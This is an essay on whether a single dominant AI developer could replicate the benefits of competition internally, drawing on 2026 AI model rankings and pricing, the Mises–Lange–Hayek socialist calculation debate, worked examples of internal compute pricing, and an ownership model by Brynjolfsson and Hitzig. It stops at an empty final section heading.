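# Can a single dominant AI developer reproduce the benefits of competition internally?

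## What rival AI developers do for one another

A dominant AI developer is a single company or state project so far ahead in artificial intelligence that no outside rival could catch up, or replace it after a failure, soon enough to affect its decisions. A company that has led for years is not dominant if rivals could take its customers within a month, because its managers will act with that threat in mind.

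No single AI developer is dominant as of December 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on it. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats the two as joint leaders. Google is close behind. Its Gemini 4 Neon has 61 points on the Intelligence Index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, third after Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

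The ranking of the top models also changes quickly. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch's index. Five days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed Carbon on that index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

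### How one developer might come to dominate

Governments could deliberately create a dominant developer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a coalition of democracies that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Much of the project's appeal comes from its monopoly, because a developer without close rivals could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. According to the proposal, the project's main drawbacks compared with regulated private enterprise are reduced innovation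 and the abuse of concentrated power.

Others debate whether to nationalize AI development. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Some months earlier, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued the opposite, saying that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always on the same grounds. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

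One company might also pull ahead without any government choosing it, a possibility Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Training runs are becoming so expensive that the market may have room for only a few developers, and a leader that automates its own research might use each model to build the next one faster until nobody could catch up. They doubt that cost alone would reduce the market to one developer. Suppose a frontier model costs C to develop and the whole market brings in R. Two developers who split the market evenly earn R/2 each, so both cover their costs whenever R is greater than 2C. A second company then has a reason to enter, even if one developer could have served everybody at half the total cost. This assumes that R stays the same after the second company enters. Price competition would reduce it, so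 the real threshold is somewhat higher. They take seriously the risk of a leader pulling far ahead through self-improvement, but think that outside oversight and forced sharing could contain it.

### One project compared with several

In their 2024 note, Hadshar and Davidson mainly consider what would change if the West merged its AGI projects into one. Racing between western companies would stop, but they expect this to make less difference than it seems, because teams inside the merged project could still race each other and regulation could slow the companies even if they stayed separate.

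Competition gives AI developers useful incentives that would disappear if they merged into a single project. A company with competitors gains by scrutinising their systems and by publishing safety research that makes it look more responsible than they do. It also gains by building safer products, provided customers want them and can tell the difference. After a merger, fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, but pooling the West's computing power would speed it up. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know which effect would be larger.

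Competition also gives companies a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project could imitate this by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. But that arrangement would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so it would be easier to reverse.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of merging is very unclear. Their best guess is that it would do net harm, mostly because it concentrates power. They call the piece a rough research note, and it relies on argument, not measurements. It gives the loss of innovation only a line or two and doesn't estimate its size. The remark about policy and survival is the most useful part for anyone who hopes to recreate competition within a single developer. Hadshar and Davidson apply it to market mechanisms and to checks on the project's power,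 but it also applies to racing teams, since managers who set up a race can end it.

### Four functions of rivalry

Rival AI developers do at least four things for one another. A dominant developer would have to replace all of them, and a substitute for competition might provide one but none of the others.

Rival developers try different ideas. Each picks its own methods and priorities, and nobody has to settle beforehand who is right. The benefit at stake is discovery, which here means finding facts, methods or wants that nobody knew before people competed to find them. In September 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon wrote about 62,000 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write) and Astra about 27,000. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on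 math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. This is modest evidence, because it shows that the companies' results differ, but outsiders cannot see how much their methods did.

Rivals also press each other to act on what they already know. A developer may know how to make a model cheaper but feel no urgency to do it. In the autumn of 2026, developers moved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days with a successor that cut the cost of an average test task from $1.05 to $0.72. The next day Google introduced Argon at half price. On 17 November OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the model before it, and a day later Google released Neon, its fourth model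 in seven weeks, with token prices 25% below Carbon's standard rate. Falling costs could account for some of these cuts, and the sequence alone does not prove that any one move answered another, but it is what one would expect if the companies were watching each other's prices.

A developer that falls behind can lose money, staff and computing power to its rivals. Each customer can leave without the company's agreement. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its lightweight Flash class. Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 41 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, so a buyer who wanted the stronger model paid OpenAI. These scores measure ability, not sales, so they don't show how many buyers did this. Google could also rely on income from its other businesses during those months, whereas a developer with nothing else to sell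 would have been hurt sooner.

Rivals also look for each other's mistakes, because they profit when customers hear about those mistakes. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and that Fable 5.2's published results left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). The point is small and self-serving, but OpenAI had a reason to publicise it that nobody at Anthropic shared.

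A rival helps with error correction (noticing that a belief, product or plan is wrong, and acting on it) even if it never comments on anyone else's work, because its products give others a standard of comparison. Outside testers can compare a developer's new model with its old one even if there are no other developers. Artificial Analysis did this with GPT-6.2 Astra and found no gain as a coding agent, although OpenAI had advertised cleaner code. Comparing models from different companies can also show that one is expensive for what it does. Neon scored 59 on the coding index at $6.86 a task, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. If Anthropic had been the only developer, buyers would have had no evidence from a rival that a similar score was possible for less than half the price.

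### The costs of rivalry

Rivals duplicate work. If n developers each spend C to reach about the same level of ability, they spend nC in total, and the extra (n − 1)C is useful only to the extent that they tried different things or restrained one another. Each developer also needs its own security, so each additional developer gives thieves another system they might breach.

Hadshar and Davidson warn that rival developers' incentive to move first could also be strong enough to make them neglect safety. The public record of releases contains hints of haste but no proof. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after the model it replaced, and the new model was better and cheaper. Seven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol as a coding agent. Artificial Analysis traced the drop to one test, on which the newer model left out key facts more often. Longer testing might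 have caught the problem, or OpenAI may have known about it and accepted it in exchange for gains elsewhere.

These drawbacks are the best reason to take internal competition seriously. An owner who controls all the teams could, in principle, decide how much they compete and on what. It could let them race on product design but forbid them to race on a dangerous training run. It could also have them share the expensive groundwork and compete only on what they build on top of it. Separate companies would struggle to agree on either arrangement, and in many places competition law would make it harder.

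### What changes when rivals share an owner

A dominant developer could divide its researchers into two teams, give each half of the computing power and promise to release whichever model turns out better. The teams would then be internal rivals, competing under the same owner. An external rival has its own owners, its own money and the right to make its own decisions, and it can win customers and survive without the dominant developer's consent. Day to day, the two arrangements may look much alike, with researchers working long hours and wanting to beat their rivals.

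Unlike rival developers, two teams inside one company draw on a single budget. The owner can keep funding the losing team or cut funding to the winning one, and no outside investor can back a team that the owner has given up on.

A single dominant developer also has one final decision-maker, while a market has several. Suppose four companies judge a good idea independently and each has a 50% chance of rejecting it. The chance that all four reject it is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, compared with 50% for a single owner with the same judgement. But having more decision-makers also makes it more likely that someone will approve a bad idea. If each company had a 10% chance of approving a dangerous project, the chance that at least one of the four went ahead would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, compared with 10% for the single owner. These figures are invented, and the differences would be smaller in practice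 because real companies copy one another. Still, they show why the same person can reasonably want many decision-makers for research ideas and only one for the most hazardous experiments.

Information moves more freely within one company than between rivals. Teams can share data, code and records of what failed, which would account for most of the savings on duplicated work. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If two teams rely on the same faulty safety test, their agreement that a model is safe adds very little evidence. Both teams also know what the owner hopes to hear, which may bias them in the same direction.

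Finally, a team at a dominant developer cannot leave and take its work along. Individual researchers can resign, but the models, computing power and customers stay behind, and by definition no other developer could offer them an equivalent place. Engineers who believe their company has chosen the wrong design can today join a competitor or found one, but under a dominant developer they can only try to persuade the management that chose it.

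Whether a dominant AI developer can replace competition internally is related to an older question, debated by the economists Mises, Lange and Hayek, of whether a planned economy could do without real markets. In practice, any internal substitute for competition has to work even when the owner dislikes the result. Suppose a second internal team finds a serious flaw in the flagship model, on which the owner has spent several years and staked its reputation, and that the team's own cheaper design avoids the flaw. An external rival with the same finding would publish it and start selling its design, but the internal team would need the owner's permission to do either.

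## Setting prices without a market: Mises, Lange and Hayek

A dominant developer that sets its teams against each other still has to decide how much computing time, money and staff each team gets. Among separate companies, the allocation depends partly on what each will pay. A company that expects more from an extra thousand chips than other buyers do can outbid them, and it takes the loss if it was wrong. Teams under one owner do not buy chips from one another, so their managers need another way to compare costs. One obvious option is a simulated price, which a planner or a rule sets inside one organisation without any exchange between separate owners. Economists have argued for a century over whether simulated prices can replace real ones. Their debate was about a socialist state, but much of it also applies to a company because it concerns the effects of single ownership.

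### Mises on costs without prices

The debate began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), that a socialist state could not work out what its own production cost. He imagined a state that owned every factory, mine and machine but gave people rations to use as they liked. Teetotallers would trade away their beer, and after enough swaps the goods would have settled exchange rates. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials who gave out three cigarettes in place of a cigar would short-change everyone who got cigarettes. People could even use money for these trades, but they would trade only consumer goods. The state would own all the machines, materials and factory buildings, so these would never change hands, and goods that nobody exchanges cannot have a money price.

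Without prices, a planner can still see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, or decide that the country wants wine more than oil. The difficulty is choosing how to produce things. Suppose the planner wants electricity and can either dam a river or extend a coal mine. The dam takes more concrete and more years, the mine takes more miners and railway wagons, and all of these have other uses. Prices give these inputs a common unit, so an accountant can add up the cost of each project and compare it with what the electricity will sell for. In *Human Action* (1949), Mises gave the example of drinking water. Chemists could make it in factories, and the only reason no city does so is that a calculation in money shows that this would cost more than piping or purifying existing water.

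A market price also reflects what other people plan to do with a good. Mises argued that if a manufacturer cannot make a profit at the going price of steel, others know how to make better use of the steel. For an AI developer, the rent on a chip roughly measures what the next-highest bidder would have paid, and so what others give up when the developer takes it.

Mises allowed that planners could for a while use prices left over from the earlier market economy. These would become outdated as conditions changed, and in *Human Action* he asked what use the prices of 1900 could be to a director in 1949. He also admitted that prices leave things out. A company calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable does not count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourist traffic. The price of computing time likewise leaves out the harm a dangerous experiment might do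 to outsiders, unless somebody adds a charge for it.

Mises went too far when he concluded from this that a socialist state could have no rational economy at all. He allowed for sensible conduct "in trivial and secondary matters", and thought that the head of a household could judge its production without prices because one person can see the whole process from start to finish. His argument therefore gets stronger as the number of steps between the first input and the final product grows. AI research has many steps. One team may use computing time to clean data, a second may train a model on that data, and a third may use the model to run experiments that may or may not improve a product two years later. The value of the first team's computing time depends on all the later steps.

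### Lange's reply

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in a two-part essay, *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, published in 1936 and 1937. He thanked Mises for making socialists take accounting seriously and accepted that planners need prices, but denied that they need owners who trade. He argued that a manager only has to know the terms on which alternatives are available, and that a planning board can publish those terms.

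Hayek quotes Lange's rules at length in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948) to attack them, and the economist Jacek Kochanowicz summarises them in a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay.

1. Consumers spend their incomes as they like and workers choose their jobs. Ordinary markets set the prices of consumer goods and the level of wages.
2. The board publishes a list of prices for everything else that producers use. Managers must treat these prices as fixed.
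3. Each manager chooses the methods that give the lowest average cost, then expands output until marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) equals the price.
4. The board watches for shortages and surpluses. It raises the price of whatever is short, lowers the price of whatever is left over, and publishes a new list.

The rule about marginal cost replaces the pursuit of profit. If one more unit costs 7 to make and somebody will pay 9 for it, making it creates more value than it uses up. If it costs 11, the materials would do more good elsewhere. A manager who stops where marginal cost equals price makes exactly the units worth making, provided that the prices are right.

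Lange argued that the board could find the right prices by trial and error. It could start with guesses, because a wrong price would leave warehouses empty or overfull. It would not have to solve the millions of equations that describe a whole economy. The American economist Fred Taylor had suggested much the same method in 1928.

Lange treated capital in a similar way. The board would decide how much the country should invest in total, then look for the interest rate at which managers wanted to borrow that amount. Most of the later argument is about this part of the scheme.

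### A laboratory that prices its computing time

The procedure is easy to try on a small scale. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing time to hand out each week and posts an internal price p for each unit. Its teams pay from budgets of internal credits, and at price p they request 160 − 6p units between them. After each round, headquarters changes the price by 0.1 times excess demand, which is the number of units requested minus the 100 available:

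next p = p + 0.1 × (160 − 6p − 100) = 0.4p + 6

If headquarters starts by guessing a price of 5, the first four rounds look like this.

| Round | Price | Units requested | Shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 130 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 112 | 12 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 104.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 9.68 | 101.92 | 1.92 |

The price approaches 10, where the teams request exactly 100 units, and each round closes 60% of the remaining gap. Headquarters only counted requests and never had to know the formula 160 − 6p or what any team was working on.

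The multiplier does need to be small enough. With 0.4 in place of 0.1, the price would go from 5 to 17, then to 0.2, then to almost 24, swinging wider each time. A multiplier k changes the gap between the price and 10 by a factor of 1 − 6k per round, so in this laboratory the price settles only if k is below one third. A k of one sixth would bring the price to 10 in a single move, but to choose it, headquarters would have to know already how strongly the teams react to price. It could learn this from a few weeks of data, so the difficulty is minor.

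The more serious weakness is that the procedure takes the teams' requests as given, whether or not they are well founded. Suppose there are three teams. At a price of p, teams A and B each request 60 − 2p units and team C requests 40 − 2p. The price settles at 10, and the teams get 40, 40 and 20 units. Now suppose team C, which has an untried idea for training models, becomes much more optimistic and requests 70 − 2p. The price rises to 15, where A and B get 30 units each and C gets 40. Requests again match supply exactly, but the price would be 15 whether team C has found the most important idea in the field or is fooling itself.

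Each team bases its request on a guess about the value of research that nobody has done yet, and backs that guess with credits from headquarters. The procedure balances the teams' guesses against one another but doesn't check whether they are right. If C is wrong, A and B have lost a combined 20 units of computing time a week, the owner has lost whatever those units would have produced, and the members of C have lost some standing with their managers.

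### Mises on playing at markets

In chapter XXVI of *Human Action*, Mises attacked Lange's use of trial and error. Trial and error works, he wrote, when people can recognise the right answer independently of the search. A man who has mislaid his wallet knows it when he finds it. The chemist Paul Ehrlich tested hundreds of drugs against syphilis and could tell that number 606 was the right one because it killed the microbe without harming the patient. In business, the mark of success is profit, which shows that customers paid more for a product than its ingredients cost. Without market prices for the ingredients, nobody can calculate the profit, so the planner cannot recognise a good plan.

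Profit and loss is an outer test, a slow measure of success that the organisation does not control. Lange would say that his board has a test too, since it can see shortages and surpluses. But in the laboratory, that test shows only whether the price has balanced requests with supply, not whether the right team came first.

Some AI research does pass Mises's test. A computer-checked proof is correct whoever paid for it, and a team that sets out to halve the cost of running a model can measure whether it succeeded. For problems like these, a dominant developer can let several teams search and recognise the winner without a market. It still has no comparable way to decide whether the proof was worth the computing time that another team wanted, or whether anybody should have worked on that problem at all.

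Mises thought that Lange had confused managers with entrepreneurs. Managers run a factory within limits set by investors. Investors decide which factories exist by founding companies, lending, selling shares and closing businesses, with their own wealth at stake. If a state abolished investors and told its managers to behave as they did under capitalism, Mises wrote, people would "play market as children play war, railroad, or school".

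He considered one way round this, in which the state lends its capital to whoever offers the highest interest. The bidders would own nothing, so they could promise any rate they liked and leave the state to bear the loss. The system would favour "audacity, carelessness, and unreasonable optimism". To prevent that, the director would have to judge each project personally, which is the problem the bidding was meant to solve. Team C's request for computing time is a bid of this kind.

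Investors in ordinary capital markets risk their own money less often than Mises implied. Pension funds and salaried fund managers invest enormous sums that belong to other people, although savers can move their money elsewhere. A private dominant developer also differs from Mises's socialist state, because its owners stand to lose their own money if they back the wrong research, but there is no longer a variety of investors choosing what to back.

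### Hayek on where the data come from

Friedrich Hayek, formerly Mises's younger colleague in Vienna, replied in 1940 to Lange and to the British economist H. D. Dickinson, who had proposed nearly the same scheme. Hayek conceded that the method would not be "so entirely unreasonable" if conditions stayed roughly constant. The board could then find the right prices by trial and error and leave them alone. But he objected that conditions change all the time, and that what matters is how quickly prices adjust.

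The laboratory can show what he meant. Suppose its teams keep finding new uses for computing time, so that the price that would balance requests and supply rises by 1 every week. If g is the gap between that price and the posted one, the same rule gives

next g = 0.4g + 1

which settles at about 1.67. The posted price never catches up, and every week the teams request 10 units more than exist. Somebody has to share out the shortage by other means. Lange himself had ruled out rationing, because a price no longer measures scarcity once managers cannot buy what they want at that price.

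Hayek expected long delays because officials would have to collect reports, check them, resolve contradictions and print new price lists. A modern laboratory can reprice its computing time every minute with a short program. His objection about delay is therefore much weaker for a standard good inside one company.

His point about goods that are not standard has held up better. A board can post a price for a tonne of coal, but buyers order ships, buildings and large machines one at a time, from whichever suppliers are suitable. To price each of them, the board would have to examine the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer. An hour on a chip is something like a tonne of coal, but a place for an experimental method in the next flagship training run, or six months of a particular engineer's attention, is much more like a ship.

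Hayek's most important objection concerns the rule that managers should produce at the lowest cost. Lange wrote as if somebody already had a list of methods with their costs. But people have to find the cheapest method, and find it again when conditions change, and the person who finds it often doesn't run the existing plant. In a competitive market, a newcomer who thinks they have a cheaper method can try it at their own risk and undersell everybody else. Under Lange's scheme, the board sets the price, so nobody can undersell, and the newcomer must convince the board that the method is cheaper before testing it.

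This is the position of an engineer at a dominant developer who thinks a new design could train the same model in half the computing time. Headquarters can fund a small trial, but it decides whether the trial happens, how big it is and what counts as success. An idea that only works at large scale may never be tried at that scale.

Auditing is also difficult, because to find out whether a manager produced at the lowest possible cost, the board must examine what the manager could have done as well as what the manager did. Hayek predicted that managers audited this way would care more about being able to justify a decision than about being right. Dickinson had worried that managers without property of their own would gamble, and proposed bonuses that rose and fell with results. Hayek feared the opposite, that they would avoid any risk that someone might later call unjustified.

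Mises expected people in this position to be reckless, and Hayek expected them to be timid. Both could be right about the same laboratory, because teams have reason to promise too much when they compete for a budget and to play safe once they have it and somebody is watching for losses.

Hayek made the argument more general in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy relies on much knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week or which supplier is reliable, and this knowledge is scattered among millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know whether the cause is a closed mine or a new use for tin. A central planner would have to gather this scattered knowledge before acting on it. Whether AI could now gather it is a separate question, but some of it may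 not exist in a form that people could report.

He made this last point in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He described much of the relevant knowledge as an ability to spot opportunities, which people use only once prices have shown them where it is worth looking. He also argued that competition makes sense only where nobody knows the result beforehand, just as it would be absurd to hold a race or an examination if the organisers already knew who would win. Economists who start with known costs, products and wants assume that competition has already revealed them.

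If this is right, Lange's board is trying to process data that would not exist without the competition it replaces. Hayek acknowledged a gap in this otherwise persuasive argument. Nobody can measure what share of the possible discoveries competition has made without knowing what there was to discover. He relied instead on comparing whole societies, and thought the history of civilisation clearly showed that those that compete do better, but societies also differ in many other ways. Hayek noted that researchers could set up artificial cases in which they know the answer and the competitors do not. He thought the results would be of little interest, but they might be very useful to a company choosing between two ways of organising its research.

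He also overstated the contrast with organisations when he said that only the managers' knowledge can affect what an organisation does. Research companies let junior staff make many decisions because they know things that their managers don't. But managers still choose which decisions to delegate, and they cannot delegate a choice whose importance they have not noticed.

### What Lange got right

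Mises and Hayek often compared Lange's board with markets that work well. Lange's best points concern the markets that people actually have.

Real markets also find prices by trial and error. No shopkeeper or chipmaker knows the price that would balance supply and demand, so they set one, watch their stock and then change the price. Lange added that socialist managers would know as much, or as little, about production methods as capitalist ones. Hayek replied that this may be true of all the managers taken together, but that it does not give the board their knowledge. That reply seems weak for routine production, because Lange leaves the choice of methods to the managers and the board only counts surpluses. It is much stronger for new investment, where the board must judge the alternatives to decide which plant should grow.

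Monopoly also distorts real prices, so a simulated price can be better than a real one. Suppose one company owned the laboratory's 100 units of computing time and sold them to independent customers with the same total demand, 160 − 6p. If running the machines cost nothing, the company would earn the most by charging 13.33 per unit. It would then sell 80 units for about 1,067 and leave 20 idle, since selling all 100 at 10 each would bring in only 1,000. Lange's rule would set the price at 10, so all 100 units would be used. A dominant developer that prices computing time internally by this rule may therefore use it better than outside customers renting from a monopolist.

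Lange also argued that a planner could invest for the long term without following short-lived changes of opinion in financial markets. This is an advantage for research that might take ten years to produce results, but the planner could just as easily ignore a justified warning from those markets.

Many economists once thought that Lange had won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), which sides firmly with Mises, quotes the American economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled being dazzled by Lange's articles as a student in the 1930s. Lange argued that a planning board could set prices just by watching the stock in its warehouses. By 1990, with communist governments collapsing, Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right. Opinion has shifted again since 2010. Duncan Foley argued in 2020 that the whole debate missed the social relations through which people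 organise production. He also found it ironic that the groundwork for electronic computers was appearing in the same period as Mises's argument.

Lange did not defend his scheme for long. Kowalik (1987) reports in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange received Hayek's article in the summer of 1940 and promised a reply that autumn, but never wrote it. In 1945 he gave up on a second edition of his book because its contents were too far from what he now believed. Kowalik thinks the most likely reason is that Lange had moved towards a mixed economy with fully working markets. Lange returned to the argument only about a quarter of a century after receiving Hayek's article, in an essay about computers published in 1967, after his death. This history does not refute his model, but Hayek's objections about investment never received a direct answer from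 the person best placed to give one.

### How large a company can grow before it loses its prices

Large companies are a puzzle for this argument because they can work out their costs even though they own thousands of machines that never change hands. Mises had seen the explanation in 1920, when he wrote that enterprises owned by states and cities could calculate because a market economy surrounded them. They could see which technical improvements had succeeded in private companies and could express their own costs and receipts in market prices. In *Human Action* he said much the same of Soviet Russia, whose planners consulted foreign prices.

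In *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), the American economist Murray Rothbard used this observation to argue that there is a limit to the size of companies. Suppose a company makes a part in one division and uses it in another. If other companies trade the same part, the managers can charge the second division the outside price and see which division is making money. If the company takes over every producer and every user of the part, there is no longer an outside price, and any figure the accountants enter is arbitrary. With each such takeover, the company loses the ability to calculate in another area. A company that owned everything would have the problem that Mises described. Peter Klein's *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (1996) developed this into a theory of the firm, in which a company's internal prices are useful only to the extent that they are based on prices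 in outside markets.

A hypothetical example with chips shows how this might affect a dominant AI developer. Suppose that anyone can rent a certain chip for $3 an hour and that a project needs a million hours. The project costs the developer $3 million even if it owns the chips, because it could have rented them to somebody else. Now suppose that the developer buys the only company that makes such chips and stops selling or renting them to outsiders. Its accountants can still add up wages, electricity and materials and might arrive at $1 an hour. But that figure covers only the cost of making and running the chips, and leaves out the value of what else people could have done with them. If headquarters posts a price of $1, its teams will probably request far more hours than exist. It can raise the price until requests match the available hours, as Lange proposed, and the result will then depend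 on how many credits it gave each team.

The loss of market prices is gradual. The developer would still buy electricity, factory equipment and raw materials at outside prices, and it would still sell its products to customers who can refuse to pay. It would know its total profit quite well but find it much harder to tell which of its activities had earned it. A monopoly's profit can stay high for years while some of its projects waste money.

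A developer can also make outside prices less informative without buying any suppliers. If it buys 80% of the world's supply of an advanced chip, the market price mostly reflects its own teams' demand. Its own decision to double a training budget would raise the price, and the increase would then look like evidence that chips had become more valuable.

Cloud computing would probably keep useful prices for longer. Banks, drug companies and universities rent ordinary computing, and they would continue to bid for it even without rival AI developers. Fewer bids would remain for very large clusters, in which tens of thousands of chips work on one training run, because few organisations other than AI developers have a use for them. Without external rivals, a dominant developer could look up the rent on one chip but would have little evidence of how much more the chips are worth when connected.

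Researchers' pay may be the most fragile of these prices. When two developers bid for the same engineer, each offer is evidence of what well-informed outsiders think the engineer can do. If one developer dominated, the best outside offers would come from universities, banks and software companies, which pay for general ability and have less use for experience in training the largest models. The dominant developer could then pay its specialists less, but it would have to rely on its managers' opinions to identify the exceptional ones, and fewer people might learn to train such models.

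Rothbard and Klein's argument does not give a size at which a company becomes too large for economic calculation. Companies have long made specialised parts that nobody else buys, priced them based on cost and survived. But most of them had rivals whose final products served as a check, so their survival is weak evidence about a company without rivals. A dominant developer that took the argument seriously could rent a tenth of its best chips to outsiders by open auction and charge its own teams the resulting price. That price would be informative only if the bidders included people with ambitious uses for the chips, some of whom would want to build a rival.

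## Whether AI lets headquarters know enough to plan

Lange's posted prices let headquarters manage without knowing what its teams know. If AI could bring that knowledge to headquarters, a dominant developer might need neither prices nor an internal market. The developer could have an AI read every experiment log, message and line of code in the company, judge whether team C's untried idea deserved more computing time, and compare it with what the other teams would do with the same chips.

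The hope that computing will let planners know enough is an old one. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes a late essay by Lange that described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". It also quotes Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, who expected planning to spread over the next three decades because data and AI would let planners predict market forces.

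### A model of central ownership

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the argument its most precise form in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a chain with two cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can put effort into the business as a whole. No contract can cover all of this effort, so how much people put in depends on how much they expect to gain from it.

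Ownership matters because it determines what each side could do if they fell out. A manager who only works at a café would leave with nothing, and so has less reason to study the neighbourhood than a manager who owns the café and could keep running it alone.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ (at least 1) is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The local autonomy share α (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager with one café could still realise without headquarters.

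Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Let v be what a little extra effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and one café. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is then

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one.

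The weight on α is a half because the manager arrives before headquarters in half of the possible orders. Multiplying both lines by 6/v shows that managers have more reason to make an effort under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α, which means λ > 1.6 if α is 0.2. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall if λ passes this threshold.

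Hayek's point about local knowledge changes who should own the cafés. If each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot pass on, headquarters gains nothing by owning the buildings, and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is removing this obstacle, because it can extract from sales records, recordings and work logs much of what people used to know only from being there. Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it along with the cafés, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

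The other obstacle is attention. With N managers, headquarters may be able to process only K of their assets in each round of decisions, and only those assets benefit from coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten managers, this gives the following thresholds.

| Assets headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
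| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.22 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

Doubling the capacity of headquarters halves the coordination gain it needs. AI could plausibly double that capacity many times, since a model can read thousands of pages at once and look up the rest.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can still be better when λ falls below the threshold, for example if headquarters' effort matters far more than the managers' effort. Missing the threshold would therefore not prove that a developer should give its teams more independence.

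Nobody has measured λ or α for an AI developer, but one guess is that λ is high and α is low, which would favour headquarters. The teams that prepare data, design models and run the chips all contribute to the same flagship model, so coordinating them is worth a lot, and none of them could do much without the others.

### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local even with very capable AI. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. Communication can be too slow, so a rover on Mars must often act alone because messages from Earth take minutes to arrive. Machines, like people, cannot write contracts for every contingency, and laws may require a human to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. They also concede that local decisions may work better during turbulence,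 innovation or uncertainty. They treat this as a feature of the transition to advanced AI, but a laboratory at the frontier of research faces these conditions most of the time.

Their evidence comes mainly from shops. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. Both companies took decisions away from local managers and did well, but they were selling goods that customers already knew, so headquarters did not have to work out whether people would like a product that did not exist yet.

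Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that knowledge can also move away from headquarters. Much of what a franchise knows about marketing and supply is held at headquarters, and a restaurant owner with a good AI might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb expects competition between AI models to limit how much power their developers can gather. A dominant developer would not face that limit, so it could decide which abilities the restaurant owner gets and keep the best ones for itself.

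### A firm run by copies

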